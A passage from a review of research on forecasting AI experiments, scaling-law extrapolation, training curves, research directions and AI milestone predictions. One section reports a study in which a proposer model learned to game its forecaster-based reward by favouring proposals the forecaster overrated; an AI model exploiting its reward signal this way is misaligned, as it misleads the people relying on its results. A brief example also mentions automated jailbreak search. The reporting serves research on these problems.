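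Splitting the work did not seem to hurt the models' performance. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 as the Researcher and 0.80 when it did both jobs. Having a clear score to aim for seems to matter more. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. Much real research has no such score, so the multipliers may overstate the models' abilities.

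One subtest asks for forecasts directly. The forecaster sees the task, a description of an experiment, and the earlier experiments from the same attempt with their scores. It predicts the new validation score, which is the score on data set aside to guide development. The error on each experiment is:

Scaled error = |predicted score − real score| / average earlier change between scores

Jaffe and Sherburn cap this error at 2 so that a few wild predictions don't dominate the average. Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.608, and the lowest error that chance allows is 0.211. Models have closed half of that gap, with an error of about 0.41. They have closed about 43% of the gap from the harder baseline of repeating the best score so far.

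### The noise floor

The limit of 0.211 comes from the 24 experiments that Jaffe and Sherburn ran nine times each. Each run used a different random seed, a number that determines random choices such as a model's starting weights, so the nine scores differed. An ideal forecaster would know an experiment's average score but could not know whether a particular run would score above or below it by chance.

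If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the ideal forecaster misses by about 0.8 × s on average. Suppose scores in an attempt usually change by 0.010 from one experiment to the next, and repeats of the same experiment have a standard deviation of 0.0026. The ideal forecaster then misses by 0.0021 on average, which is a scaled error of 0.21 (0.0021 / 0.010). The lowest achievable error is probably somewhat higher, because the Coder can carry out the same description in slightly different ways, and the repeats did not measure that variation.

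Noise limits R² as well:

Highest possible R² = 1 − (variance due to noise / variance of outcomes)

Bansal and colleagues ran each idea once, so they could not estimate how much noise limits a forecaster's score. If noise caused a fifth of the variance in their outcomes, a perfect forecaster would score 0.8, and Opus 5.5's score of 0.49 would be about 60% of the maximum.

Noise can also be larger than the differences a lab cares about. In the pretraining experiments where Claude Opus 5 missed an average improvement of 0.0028 bits per byte, Wang and colleagues trained the unchanged reference model three times and found a standard deviation of 0.0054. Some of the "best" ideas in those pools probably just had lucky runs. The strongest human experts in TasteVal measured the spread between repeats in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that, while Fable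 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

### Forecasters with records of past runs

Results from earlier experiments can greatly improve forecasts. Across five sets of experiments, Wang and colleagues found that using these results raised the average rank correlation between predicted and real gains from 0.51 to 0.77.

Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) used far more records in *MLE-World*, fine-tuning a small, 4-billion-parameter model on 497,056 logged runs of machine-learning programs from 17 Kaggle tasks. The model's input is a program, the installed software, a summary of the data and the time limit. Unlike methods that extend a partly finished training curve, it uses nothing from the run itself. It predicts everything the program will print, including any crash and the validation score.

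The researchers tested the model on 1,700 held-out programs, none of which had a detected near-copy among the others written for the same task, but all of which came from the same 17 tasks as the training data. The model's predicted score was within 5% of the real one for 78.1% of the programs that produced a score. The best general-purpose model reached 18.6%, but this is a weak comparison because it had no records showing what scores are typical on each task. Predicting the median past score for the task and stage of work was within 5% of the real score 55.2% of the time, so the trained model missed about half as often as this baseline.

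Most of the model's advantage depends on having been trained on the task. On three tasks that Ko and colleagues kept out of training, it correctly predicted the printed output of 53.3% of programs, compared with 42.1% for the best general-purpose model. On the tasks used in training, the figures were 77.9% and 41.1%.

A forecaster can also get worse when someone optimizes against it. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to propose changes to language-model training, and rewarded it based on the gains predicted by a second model, GPT-6 Sol. This forecaster saw the task, the proposal and 100 records of real experiments. To test the forecaster, they ran four proposals for each of 60 situations, drawn from seven tasks whose model sizes or training budgets differed from those in the records. They measured how often it ordered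 two proposals correctly, with chance (50%) as the only baseline.

With fixed records, accuracy fell from 72% early in training to 37% at the end. The proposing model had learned to make suggestions that the forecaster overrated. One was an optimizer change that the forecaster predicted would improve the small NanoChat models, but it made them worse. This change rose from 30% to 79% of the proposals for those models.

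Lin and colleagues prevented most of this decline by periodically running the highest-rated proposals and adding the results to the records. The NanoChat change then fell to 8% of proposals, and accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%. Under the Gaussian model above, that accuracy corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.34 to 0.56. This was still enough to train a proposer whose ideas for standard language models improved results by an average of 0.017 bits per byte when tested, compared with 0.007 for GPT-6 Sol's own ideas.

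A lab that uses a forecaster to filter ideas generated by an AI system could run into the same problem, even if the forecaster scored well on last year's experiments. The ideas the forecaster ranks highest may be the ones it gets wrong.

### Benchmark scores from descriptions

Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, kept the model fixed and varied the benchmark. The forecaster reads a description of a benchmark, without its name or any results, and predicts the score of GPT-4 or GPT-4o from 0 to 100. They collected 2,290 of these models' scores from published papers.

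GPT-5 had an average error of 14.8 points on results from 2025, after its training cutoff. Predicting the test set's average score every time gave an error of 23.0, so GPT-5's error was about 36% lower. Its error on older results was almost the same, at 14.7, which suggests that it was not simply remembering them. In a small pilot, seven doctoral students made 140 predictions with an average error of 19.6, compared with 21.7 for always predicting the average score on the same questions.

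A 15-point error is too large for many decisions. If a benchmark's predicted score is 75, the actual score could easily be 60, which leaves plenty of room for progress, or 90, which leaves almost none. Park and colleagues see more promise in ordering variants of the same test by difficulty, a task on which GPT-5 did much better than chance.

GPT-5 also predicted 79 results from new papers that search engines had not yet indexed. Without search, its error was 15.0 points, compared with 25.5 for the average score. This is good evidence against memorization, but it was not a live test, because the papers already contained the results.

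### How new the outcomes were

The five studies use different measures, so their scores can't be ranked against each other. The studies also differ in how much the forecaster could have known about each outcome.

| Study | Outcomes in the test | Related results available to the forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | New runs on public competitions | The current score, and anything its training data held about the competition |
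| Jaffe and Sherburn | New runs on secret tasks | Earlier scores from the same attempt |
| Ko and colleagues | New programs on public competitions | About 500,000 runs on the same tasks |
| Lin and colleagues | New runs at new model sizes or budgets | 100 to 236 runs, mainly from the same model families |
| Park and colleagues | Published results, many from after the training cutoff | Anything its training data held about similar benchmarks |

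Running a new experiment doesn't prevent a model from using old knowledge to predict the result. In one of the competitions that Bansal and colleagues used, the task is to predict whether a person who requests a free pizza online will get one. Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column that shows whether the giver's username is known. This nearly reveals the answer, because there is a giver only if the request succeeded. The score rose by 2.75σ. Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of 2.96σ, and Kimi K3 had predicted a fall of 0.54σ. Opus may have inferred the effect from the code, or it may have learned the trick from old discussions of the competition.

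TasteVal gives the best protection against this, since its tasks have never been public. Its forecasters saw earlier scores from the same attempt, but a lab would have those too, and the two baselines show how well a forecaster can predict from the scores alone. The main uncertainty is whether the results apply to larger experiments. TasteVal used a single chip, Bansal and colleagues stopped every run after 15 minutes, and the largest model in the held-out tasks of Lin and colleagues had 486 million parameters. All five studies also tested forecasts only on experiments that somebody had run, but a lab that relies on a forecaster will never run most of the ideas it rejects.

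## Predicting training runs and scaling choices

A lab can repeat a small experiment many times, but it may train its largest model only once. To predict the loss of that run, researchers train a series of smaller models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to the larger size. Such a curve is a scaling law, and its usual form is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model trains on. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The other two terms are the extra loss from limited model size and limited data, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.3, doubling the model's size reduces the model-size term by 19%.

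The constant E matters a lot when extrapolating to much larger models. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted curves to the five smallest models in Pythia, a public family of language models, and used them to predict the loss of the three largest. A curve without the constant underestimated the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model by 0.50 nats (a nat is the usual unit of loss). Adding the constant cut the average error from 22% to 6% for models trained on the standard dataset, and from 22% to 10% for those trained on a version without duplicates.

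### Two curves that fit the same runs

Suppose a lab trains four models with 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of compute, and wants to predict a run with 80 units. It uses a simpler formula with a single term for compute, C. Two of the curves it could fit are:

| Compute | Measured loss | Curve A: 2.0 + 1.5/C^0.3 | Curve B: 1.5 + 1.99/C^0.205 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.495 | 3.500 | 3.490 |
| 2 | 3.222 | 3.218 | 3.226 |
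| 4 | 2.994 | 2.990 | 2.998 |
| 8 | 2.802 | 2.804 | 2.799 |
| 80 | not yet run | 2.403 | 2.310 |

Both curves typically miss the small runs by 0.004 nats. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a standard deviation of 0.006 nats between small runs that differed only in their random seed. The misses are smaller than this chance variation, so the four runs give the lab no reason to prefer either curve. But at 80 units the curves are 0.093 nats apart. If curve A is right, the lab would need about 190 units to reach the loss that curve B predicts for 80.

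Fits to real training runs can be far more ambiguous. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the five constants of the full formula to four published sets of runs. They used the standard method, which starts from a grid of guesses, adjusts each until it stops improving and keeps the best. They then searched for other curves that fitted the same runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

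Part of that range arises because the standard method fails to find the best fit. Its fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the minimum. Better fitting doesn't remove the problem, because on artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore recommend reporting the range of predictions from all nearly optimal curves and provide an algorithm that calculates it.

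The best-known faulty fit is in the 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues that introduced the Chinchilla model. The study estimated in three ways how a lab should divide its compute between model size and data, and one estimate disagreed with the other two. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from the published plots and traced the disagreement to a fitting program that had stopped too early and to rounded constants in the 2022 paper. Even slight rounding can matter, since changing an exponent from 0.285 to 0.28 makes the data term 15% larger at a trillion tokens.

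Chinchilla's confidence intervals were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that narrow would have required over 600,000 runs, while the Chinchilla researchers probably had fewer than 500. Because the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, the intervals should have been about 35 times wider. The corrected fit agreed with the other two methods, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed the advice on dividing compute. But anyone who used the published curve to forecast a loss would have made a biased forecast and been far too confident in it.

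### Fixing the forecast before the run

A researcher who already knows the result at 80 units can report whichever curve came closer. An honest test prevents this by having the researcher fit curves to the small runs and record the chosen curve, the rule for choosing it, and the predicted loss before looking at the larger run.

The rule has to cover the formula, the fitting method and which runs to include. In a reanalysis of the Chinchilla runs, *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* excluded those with a loss above 3.15 to remove short runs that its data did not otherwise identify. That threshold may be sensible, but someone who had already seen the larger runs could pick one that improves the forecast. They could choose the formula the same way. In *Skaling* (2026), a formula that links the size and data terms cut the error on the most distant predictions by 84% when fitted to a restricted subset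 of the runs, but by only 6% when fitted to the full set.

Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, has run such a test with Delphi, a series of models that share one training recipe. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the team registered a forecast of the largest model's final loss before training it. The model had 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the training run and was within 0.2% of the actual loss. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a similar success in particle physics, where a law fitted to small runs predicted the losses of five later models to within 1%, even though those models used up to 113 times as much compute.

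These successes depend on more than the formula. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several forecasts of seven larger Delphi runs. A plain fit of the formula to the 81 small runs missed by an average of 0.149 nats, while the Delphi team's earlier forecast missed by 0.018. A machine-learning method that corrected the plain fit missed by 0.009, but this was a backtest on finished runs. Its error was 0.032 on the largest run and 0.005 or 0.006 on the others.

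### Whether small runs pick the right option

Labs often use small runs to choose between options, such as two datasets, rather than to predict a loss. This only requires getting the order right, so an error that affects both options equally doesn't change the choice. But their curves can cross. If curves A and B described two datasets, the small runs would show a near tie, but dataset B would be clearly better at 80 units.

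*DataDecide* (2025) tested how well small models predict which training dataset will be better for a larger model. It compared 25 datasets by training models on each at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Predicting how the datasets would rank at the largest size took much less compute on MMLU and ARC, two sets of exam-style questions, than on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the likely continuation of a text. The ranking on SocialIQA, which covers social situations, was hard to predict from models of any size.

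More recent studies have found that the better choice can reverse between models of similar size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) varied how many times a model trained on the same limited data. On text derived from Wikipedia, a model with 35 million parameters reached a lower loss with 36 repetitions than with 24, but at 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave a loss 0.139 nats lower. The larger model can probably memorize repeated text more easily, so it gains less from seeing it again.

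Some apparent reversals may be noise. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared methods for training models after pretraining, and concluded that rankings at 3 billion parameters or below do not predict those at 7 billion. But the choice of loss function changed scores by only about one percentage point, while one method's scores at 3 billion parameters had a standard deviation of two points between random seeds. With differences that small, repeating the comparison at the same size with different seeds could also reverse the ranking. The researchers also found that a software bug had made many of their earlier "repeats" exact copies, which hid this variation.

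The way a lab trains its small models also affects how well they predict a large model's results. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that at standard learning rates (the size of each training step), the rank correlation between datasets' results on small and large models was below 0.75. Choosing a dataset this way could raise the large model's loss by more than 0.25 nats. Training the small models at much lower learning rates improved the rankings on nearly every measure, even though nobody would train the large model at those rates. Before relying on small runs, a lab could rank its options at two or three model sizes, with several seeds each, and check whether the order stays the same.

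### When benchmark scores break the trend

A smooth loss curve doesn't guarantee smooth progress on tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Lourie and co-authors, examined existing sets of models and found that benchmark scores followed no predictable law "more often than not". Some scores rose then fell, some showed no trend, and others stayed flat before jumping. Changing the training data or the text used to measure loss could also change the law. The paper notes that better measurement might remove some of these difficulties.

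Steady improvement in a model's ability can produce sudden jumps in its score. If a problem takes ten steps and a model must get every one right, a model that gets each step right half the time solves 0.1% of the problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. A lab whose small models all score near zero has almost nothing to extrapolate from, even though their accuracy at each step is improving.

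*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) deals with this by giving small models part of the solution as a hint, so that they score above zero. It fits one curve to scores at many hint levels and uses it to predict how larger models will do without hints. To keep the test from being trivial, the researchers left out cases where the models in a family all scored zero without hints or all scored above zero.

Another approach replaces the formula with a trained predictor. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives a neural network a language model's losses on individual tokens, because the average loss doesn't show which kinds of text the model is getting better at. Both approaches still need to be tested on each new benchmark, since a method that worked on one may fail on another.

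### Forecasting the rest of a run

Once a run has started, its early results provide more information. Zhao and colleagues gave language models the first 20% of a training run, along with its settings, a description and excerpts of code, and asked them to predict the rest. The test covers 682 public runs: 150 each from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, plus 232 community runs that individuals and groups had posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The models forecast eight later points in each run, for a total of 5,456 targets.

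The baseline repeats the last observed value. For each run, Zhao and colleagues divide the forecaster's error by the baseline's, then take the geometric mean of these ratios and subtract it from 1. A skill of 0.66 therefore means that the geometric mean was 0.34, not that the forecaster removed 66% of the total error. In their example, a forecaster cuts the error on one run from 0.20 to 0.05 and raises it on another from 0.20 to 0.30. Its skill is 0.39, although the total error fell by only 12.5%.

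The best curve fitter was LC-PFN, a neural network trained on artificial learning curves that sees nothing but the early part of the curve.

| Runs | Best language model | LC-PFN |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning losses | 0.66 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning, mostly rewards | 0.43 (Claude Opus 5) | 0.13 |
| Community runs | 0.31 (Claude Opus 5) | 0.07 |

On smooth losses, the lead of 0.04 could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.08. The lead on reinforcement learning is much less likely to be due to chance, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.41. Reward curves are noisy, so a curve fitter can extract little from them. About a third of Claude's lead came from the description and code.

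Extra information could also make forecasts worse. On smooth losses, Claude scored 0.71 from the curve alone, clearly better than LC-PFN, but 0.65 with all the information. Most of the decline in score came from fine-tuning runs that went through their data several times. Once the prompt stated the number of passes, Claude predicted a typical fall in loss 2.7 times as large as the real one. Its explanations usually mentioned memorization or overfitting, which are real effects of repeated data, but it greatly overestimated their size.

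Community runs were harder to predict mainly because their logs were sparse. A typical community log had 7 measurements in each 2% of the run, compared with 59 in the other sets. When Zhao and colleagues thinned the better logs and added noise to match, even a smooth curve fitted to the complete run became almost as inaccurate as it was on the community runs.

No method reliably flagged runs that were going to fail. When the data stopped 2% of the budget before a failure, the best models rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one about three times in four. In a more realistic test that allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best language model caught 36% of failures and a conventional statistical method caught 41%. A simple threshold on one logged quantity caught 51%, but Zhao and colleagues excluded it because they had used the same quantity to label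 38 of the 100 failures.

Records of similar runs helped the most. Adding the complete curves of three related runs cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error in predicting losses by 39%, while adding random runs made almost no difference. Tools for running code and searching the literature also helped little. A forecaster didn't have to be a language model to benefit from related runs. With the same three runs, FT-PFN, another small network for predicting learning curves, reached a skill of 0.82, compared with 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

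### Shared histories and public runs

Logs from different training runs often share part of their history, because a researcher may resume an interrupted run or start several runs from one saved model. If one of these logs goes into the training set and another into the test set, a forecaster can copy part of the answer from its training data. Zhao and colleagues therefore grouped all runs linked in this way into a lineage and put each lineage entirely in either the training set or the test set.

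They also removed the test runs' sweep families from the training data. A sweep is a set of runs that differ only in a few settings, such as the learning rate, so its curves often look alike. A simple method that copies the five most similar curves had a skill of 0.85 when it could use other runs from the same sweep, higher than any language model in the main comparison. Without those runs, it scored 0.57. A lab forecasting another run in a familiar sweep could fairly use the other runs, but the 0.85 doesn't measure how well the method would do on a new experiment.

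Zhao and colleagues later found 22 records indirectly linked to test runs in the training data for some of the small models they had trained as forecasters. After they removed the records and retrained the affected 2-billion-parameter models, the models' skill at predicting losses changed by at most 0.022.

Before evaluating any model, the researchers froze the three main test sets with content hashes, short codes calculated from a file that change if the file is altered. For the community runs, they fixed the selection rule and the prompts in advance, so they could not drop inconvenient runs after seeing the scores.

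Even if the files are frozen, a language model may have seen these public runs during training, and OpenAI has not documented the training cutoffs of the GPT-5.6 models. Zhao and colleagues therefore collected 129 runs that began after 26 September 2026, when the models and prompts were already fixed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 0.74, compared with 0.64 for LC-PFN, so their skill at predicting losses doesn't depend on remembering the results. A conventional regression method trained on past runs scored 0.76. There is less evidence on rewards, because only 19 of the new runs used reinforcement learning.

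The community prompts also had a leak, because some settings, including the shape of the learning-rate schedule, came from the complete log instead of its first 20%. Using only the early part would have changed the schedule label for 118 of the 232 runs. But the leak can't account for most of the models' skill, because removing all the context raised the error of the two GPT models by about 15% and left Claude's almost unchanged.

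### Choosing which runs to continue

A lab could use these forecasts to stop unpromising runs early. To test this, Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models. Half had a code change that froze part of the model after the first 20% of training, the part shown to the forecasters, so the early curves showed no sign of its effect. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs where only one run had the change. Picking the run that was ahead at the 20% mark was right 46% of the time.

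This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the change always hurt, so the rule "any described change hurts" would also have got all 36 pairs right. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained another 72 models, in which the described change hurt in 18 pairs and helped in 18. GPT-5.6 Sol got all 36 right and Claude got 35, while always predicting the same direction would get 18. Without the descriptions, both forecasters were close to chance. They had evidently understood the change, but it was a single mechanism with effects more than ten times the variation between seeds, and most of the changes a lab tries are much less obvious.

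The saving in compute comes from a replay of ten finished pretraining sweeps with 85 runs. Every run gets 20% of its budget, and only the m most promising of n runs continue. The cost, as a share of training them all, is:

Cost = 0.2 + 0.8 × m/n

With GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts, continuing one run per sweep was enough to get within 1% of the best result on average, as a share of the range of results in the sweep. Getting that close by continuing the runs that were already ahead required a quarter of the runs in the six Marin sweeps and half in four sweeps from another project, DCLM. The forecasts saved 33.5% of the compute in the Marin sweeps and 42.6% in the DCLM sweeps.

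These savings are fragile. GPT-5.6 Sol barely met the 1% target on the Marin sweeps, and Zhao and colleagues tested only three options: one run, a quarter of the runs or half of them. Across all the sweeps they replayed, no forecaster did significantly better than continuing the runs already in the lead. On the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning sweeps, the forecasts brought no improvement.

A higher skill score didn't guarantee better choices. On the Marin sweeps, Claude had a skill of 0.80 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 0.75, but the single run Claude would have continued was worse than the best run by an average of 19% of the range. If a forecaster's predictions are 0.1 nats too high for every run in a sweep, its skill score falls but its choice of run stays the same, while small errors in different directions can put the wrong run first. In simulations with independent errors, a forecaster needed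 a skill of about 0.95 before a lab could, in most cases, safely keep only one pretraining run per sweep. A test of whether forecasts save compute therefore has to score the predicted order of the runs as well as the predicted values.

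## Predicting research directions and dates of AI milestones

To score a prediction about where a field is heading, someone has to decide whether later research counts as what the forecaster predicted. Forecasts of a training run's final loss don't require this judgment, because anyone can compare them with the measured loss.

### Matching ideas to later papers

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced IdeaForecastBench, a benchmark for predicting research directions. It sorts machine-learning papers into 52 overlapping topics, such as medical imaging and reinforcement learning, and uses 12 monthly as-of dates from July 2024 to June 2025. There are 624 episodes, one for each topic and date. In each episode, the forecaster sees earlier papers on the topic and proposes up to five ideas, each with a problem and an approach.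 The targets are the papers submitted over roughly the next four months.

For each idea, a similarity search finds the 10 closest later papers. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then gives each paper three scores from 0 to 3, for addressing the same problem, using the same method, and how specifically it carries out the idea. A paper matches if its problem and method scores total at least 5 and its specificity score is at least 2. In one example, the forecast was an automated search for jailbreaks that plans its tactics over several turns of conversation. A paper whose system chose among seven known attacks matched, but one whose system discovered its own strategies did not, because it scored only 1 for specificity.

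The best prompting method had the model summarize recent papers in a paragraph and forecast from that summary. With this method, at least one of GPT-4.1's ideas matched in 75.6% of episodes. The rate was 94.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, but only 53.2% for the newer Qwen3.5-9B. This ranking is a reason to doubt that the score measures foresight.

This may be partly because Qwen2.5 proposed broader ideas. GPT-4.1-mini rated a sample of ideas for breadth from 0 to 12, without seeing any later papers. GPT-4.1's ideas averaged 3.6 and Qwen2.5-7B's averaged 6.6. Across all the rated ideas, 20.5% of the narrowest group matched, compared with 40.6% of the broadest.

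Broad ideas have an advantage because an episode contains 313 target papers on average. If an idea has a chance p of matching any one paper, and the papers are independent, its chance of matching at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)³¹³

A narrow idea that fits one paper in 1,000 has a 27% chance of a match, and a broad idea that fits one in 100 has a 96% chance. Five unrelated narrow ideas would produce at least one match in 79% of episodes.

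Li and colleagues don't claim breadth explains the whole gap. Qwen2.5-7B kept a lead of 16 points when they required full marks for specificity, although a broad idea can also get full marks. One way to adjust for breadth would be to estimate a base rate for each idea by matching it against papers from before the as-of date. An idea that would have matched in most earlier periods should earn little credit for matching again. None of the 21 forecasters in the comparison simply restated ideas from recent papers, so it would also help to score one that does.

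The scores also depend on the judge. Switching the judge to Qwen3.5-9B raised GPT-4.1's match rate from 75.6% to 82.2% but lowered the rate of a forecaster the researchers had trained from 54.5% to 29.6%. Qwen3.5-9B returned no usable judgements in 72 of the trained forecaster's episodes, but counting all 72 as matches would raise the forecaster's rate only to 41%. Human judgements are not a reliable standard either. In an earlier study, eight people labelled 340 pairs of ideas and papers, and their agreement was 0.135 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

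### Scoring proposals by similarity

In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a language model a research question and up to five earlier papers, and ask for a full proposal with a hypothesis, a method and planned experiments. They retrieve the 10 most similar papers from the 2025 machine-learning conferences and have GPT-4.1-mini rate how well each one agrees with the proposal. The highest rating becomes the proposal's score, so a proposal can score well by resembling only one later paper.

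Fine-tuning on 2024 papers raised Qwen2.5-14B's average score from 63.0 to 69.7 out of 100. But the untuned model scored 62.6 when it saw only the research question and 51.3 when it saw only the earlier papers. Its score therefore depended mostly on the question, which the researchers had derived from a 2025 paper. They told a language model to leave out the paper's key ideas, but the question still revealed which problem somebody went on to solve, and knowing that is a large part of predicting a research direction.

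Neither score shows that a predicted direction improved AI, since researchers also follow fashion and funding and seldom publish their failures. If many researchers ask the same language models for ideas, some forecasts may come true because people followed them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues describe their score as a surrogate for quality only "in the narrow sense". They had a coding agent carry out two of their model's proposals, and both improved results. To show that the score predicts success, they would need to run a random sample of high-scoring and low-scoring proposals and compare the results.

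### Forecasting particular findings

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests predictions of specific findings instead of research directions. Its benchmark, CUSP, covers 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI. The model has four types of task: answering yes/no questions about whether a result will appear by a certain date, answering multiple-choice questions about which of four approaches will solve a described problem, designing a solution, and predicting the month of the result.

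These are the scores on events after each model's training cutoff:

| Model | Training cutoff | Choosing the approach (chance 25%) | Yes/no (chance 50%) | Median date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 79.2% | 49.1% | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 69.9% | 52.6% | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 58.9% | 48.0% | 10 months late |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 53.0% | 51.9% | 26 months late |
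| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 46.6% | 52.6% | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | 43.4% | 45.3% | 4 months late |

All six models are older than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which Bansal and colleagues tested on single experiments. The two studies of research directions also used small or old models. Current models would probably do better at choosing the approach, since the newest two of the six did best, but newer models did not tend to get better yes/no scores.

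The multiple-choice task is easier than real forecasting because the question reveals that somebody will solve the problem and the options include the solution. When GPT-5.4 had to propose its own approach, a grading model rated its similarity to the researchers' approach 3.3 out of 10. The models averaged 53.4% on multiple-choice questions about AI, compared with 63.5% on those about biology.

### Yes/no questions made from altered findings

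Wu and colleagues conclude that the models are close to chance at judging whether an advance will happen. They add that always answering "no" would score 57%. This comparison may be unfair to the models because their scores are corrected for favouring one answer. With the same correction, always answering "no" might score 50%.

A larger problem is how they made the questions. They took a published finding, asked whether it would appear by a certain date, and labelled the answer "yes". They then altered the finding to make a question with the answer "no". One real finding was that drugs acting on an opioid receptor in a particular way strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the side effects. The altered question asked whether a method would show the same action on the receptor *without* strengthening the pain relief. GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "no" to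 the first question and "yes" to the second.

Both answers were sensible. The first question describes a narrow result with several conditions, and GPT-5.4 reasoned that such a specific result was unlikely to appear by the deadline. The second is less demanding, and some other drug could easily have satisfied it. The "no" label is based on what one paper found, but the question is whether anyone will show the result. A checking model removed altered questions that were vague or too close to the original, but even a clear question can be mislabeled if another laboratory reported the altered result.

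The share of questions whose correct answer is "yes" is also artificial, because Wu and colleagues wrote the questions after the results came out and their mix of real and altered findings sets that share. Of all the findings one could describe in advance in as much detail, very few will appear by a given date. A forecaster that applied this low rate to the test would answer "no" almost every time and be wrong on every real finding.

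GPT-5.4 scored only 1.2 points higher on yes/no questions about events before its training cutoff than on later ones, even though it had probably read about some of the earlier events. If knowing the literature hardly helps, the questions may not measure foresight well. However, people got 73.0% of the yes/no questions right on a sample of 100 AI events, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o with the same background material, so at least the AI questions are answerable. But the participants answered after many of the events had happened. Although they skipped any they recognized, they may still have known how the field had developed.

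The late dates are also weaker evidence than they seem. Every event in CUSP happened by March 2026, seven months after GPT-5.4's training cutoff. Suppose 48 advances will arrive over the next 48 months, one per month, and each is equally likely to arrive in any month. A good forecaster would give a median of 24 months for each. But a test that ends after seven months includes only the first seven advances, and the forecaster's medians are 17 to 23 months late for all of them. To avoid this bias, evaluators would have to include advances that have not happened yet.

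### The record on AI milestones

Questions about AI milestones can avoid this selection, because people can write them before anyone knows the answers. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. They were unusually bullish, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
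|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
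| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most benchmarks but expected only half the actual revenue and over three times the actual public concern. The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

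The survey also asked for ranges with an 80% chance of containing the result. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did, so people were overconfident about revenue, the quantity they forecast worst.

Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts by Todd and others with results up to October. Todd had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion in July.

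METR's time horizon is the length of software task that a model can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the published record for the 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed, and Todd dates the first 3-hour result to April.

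Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic. However, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress.

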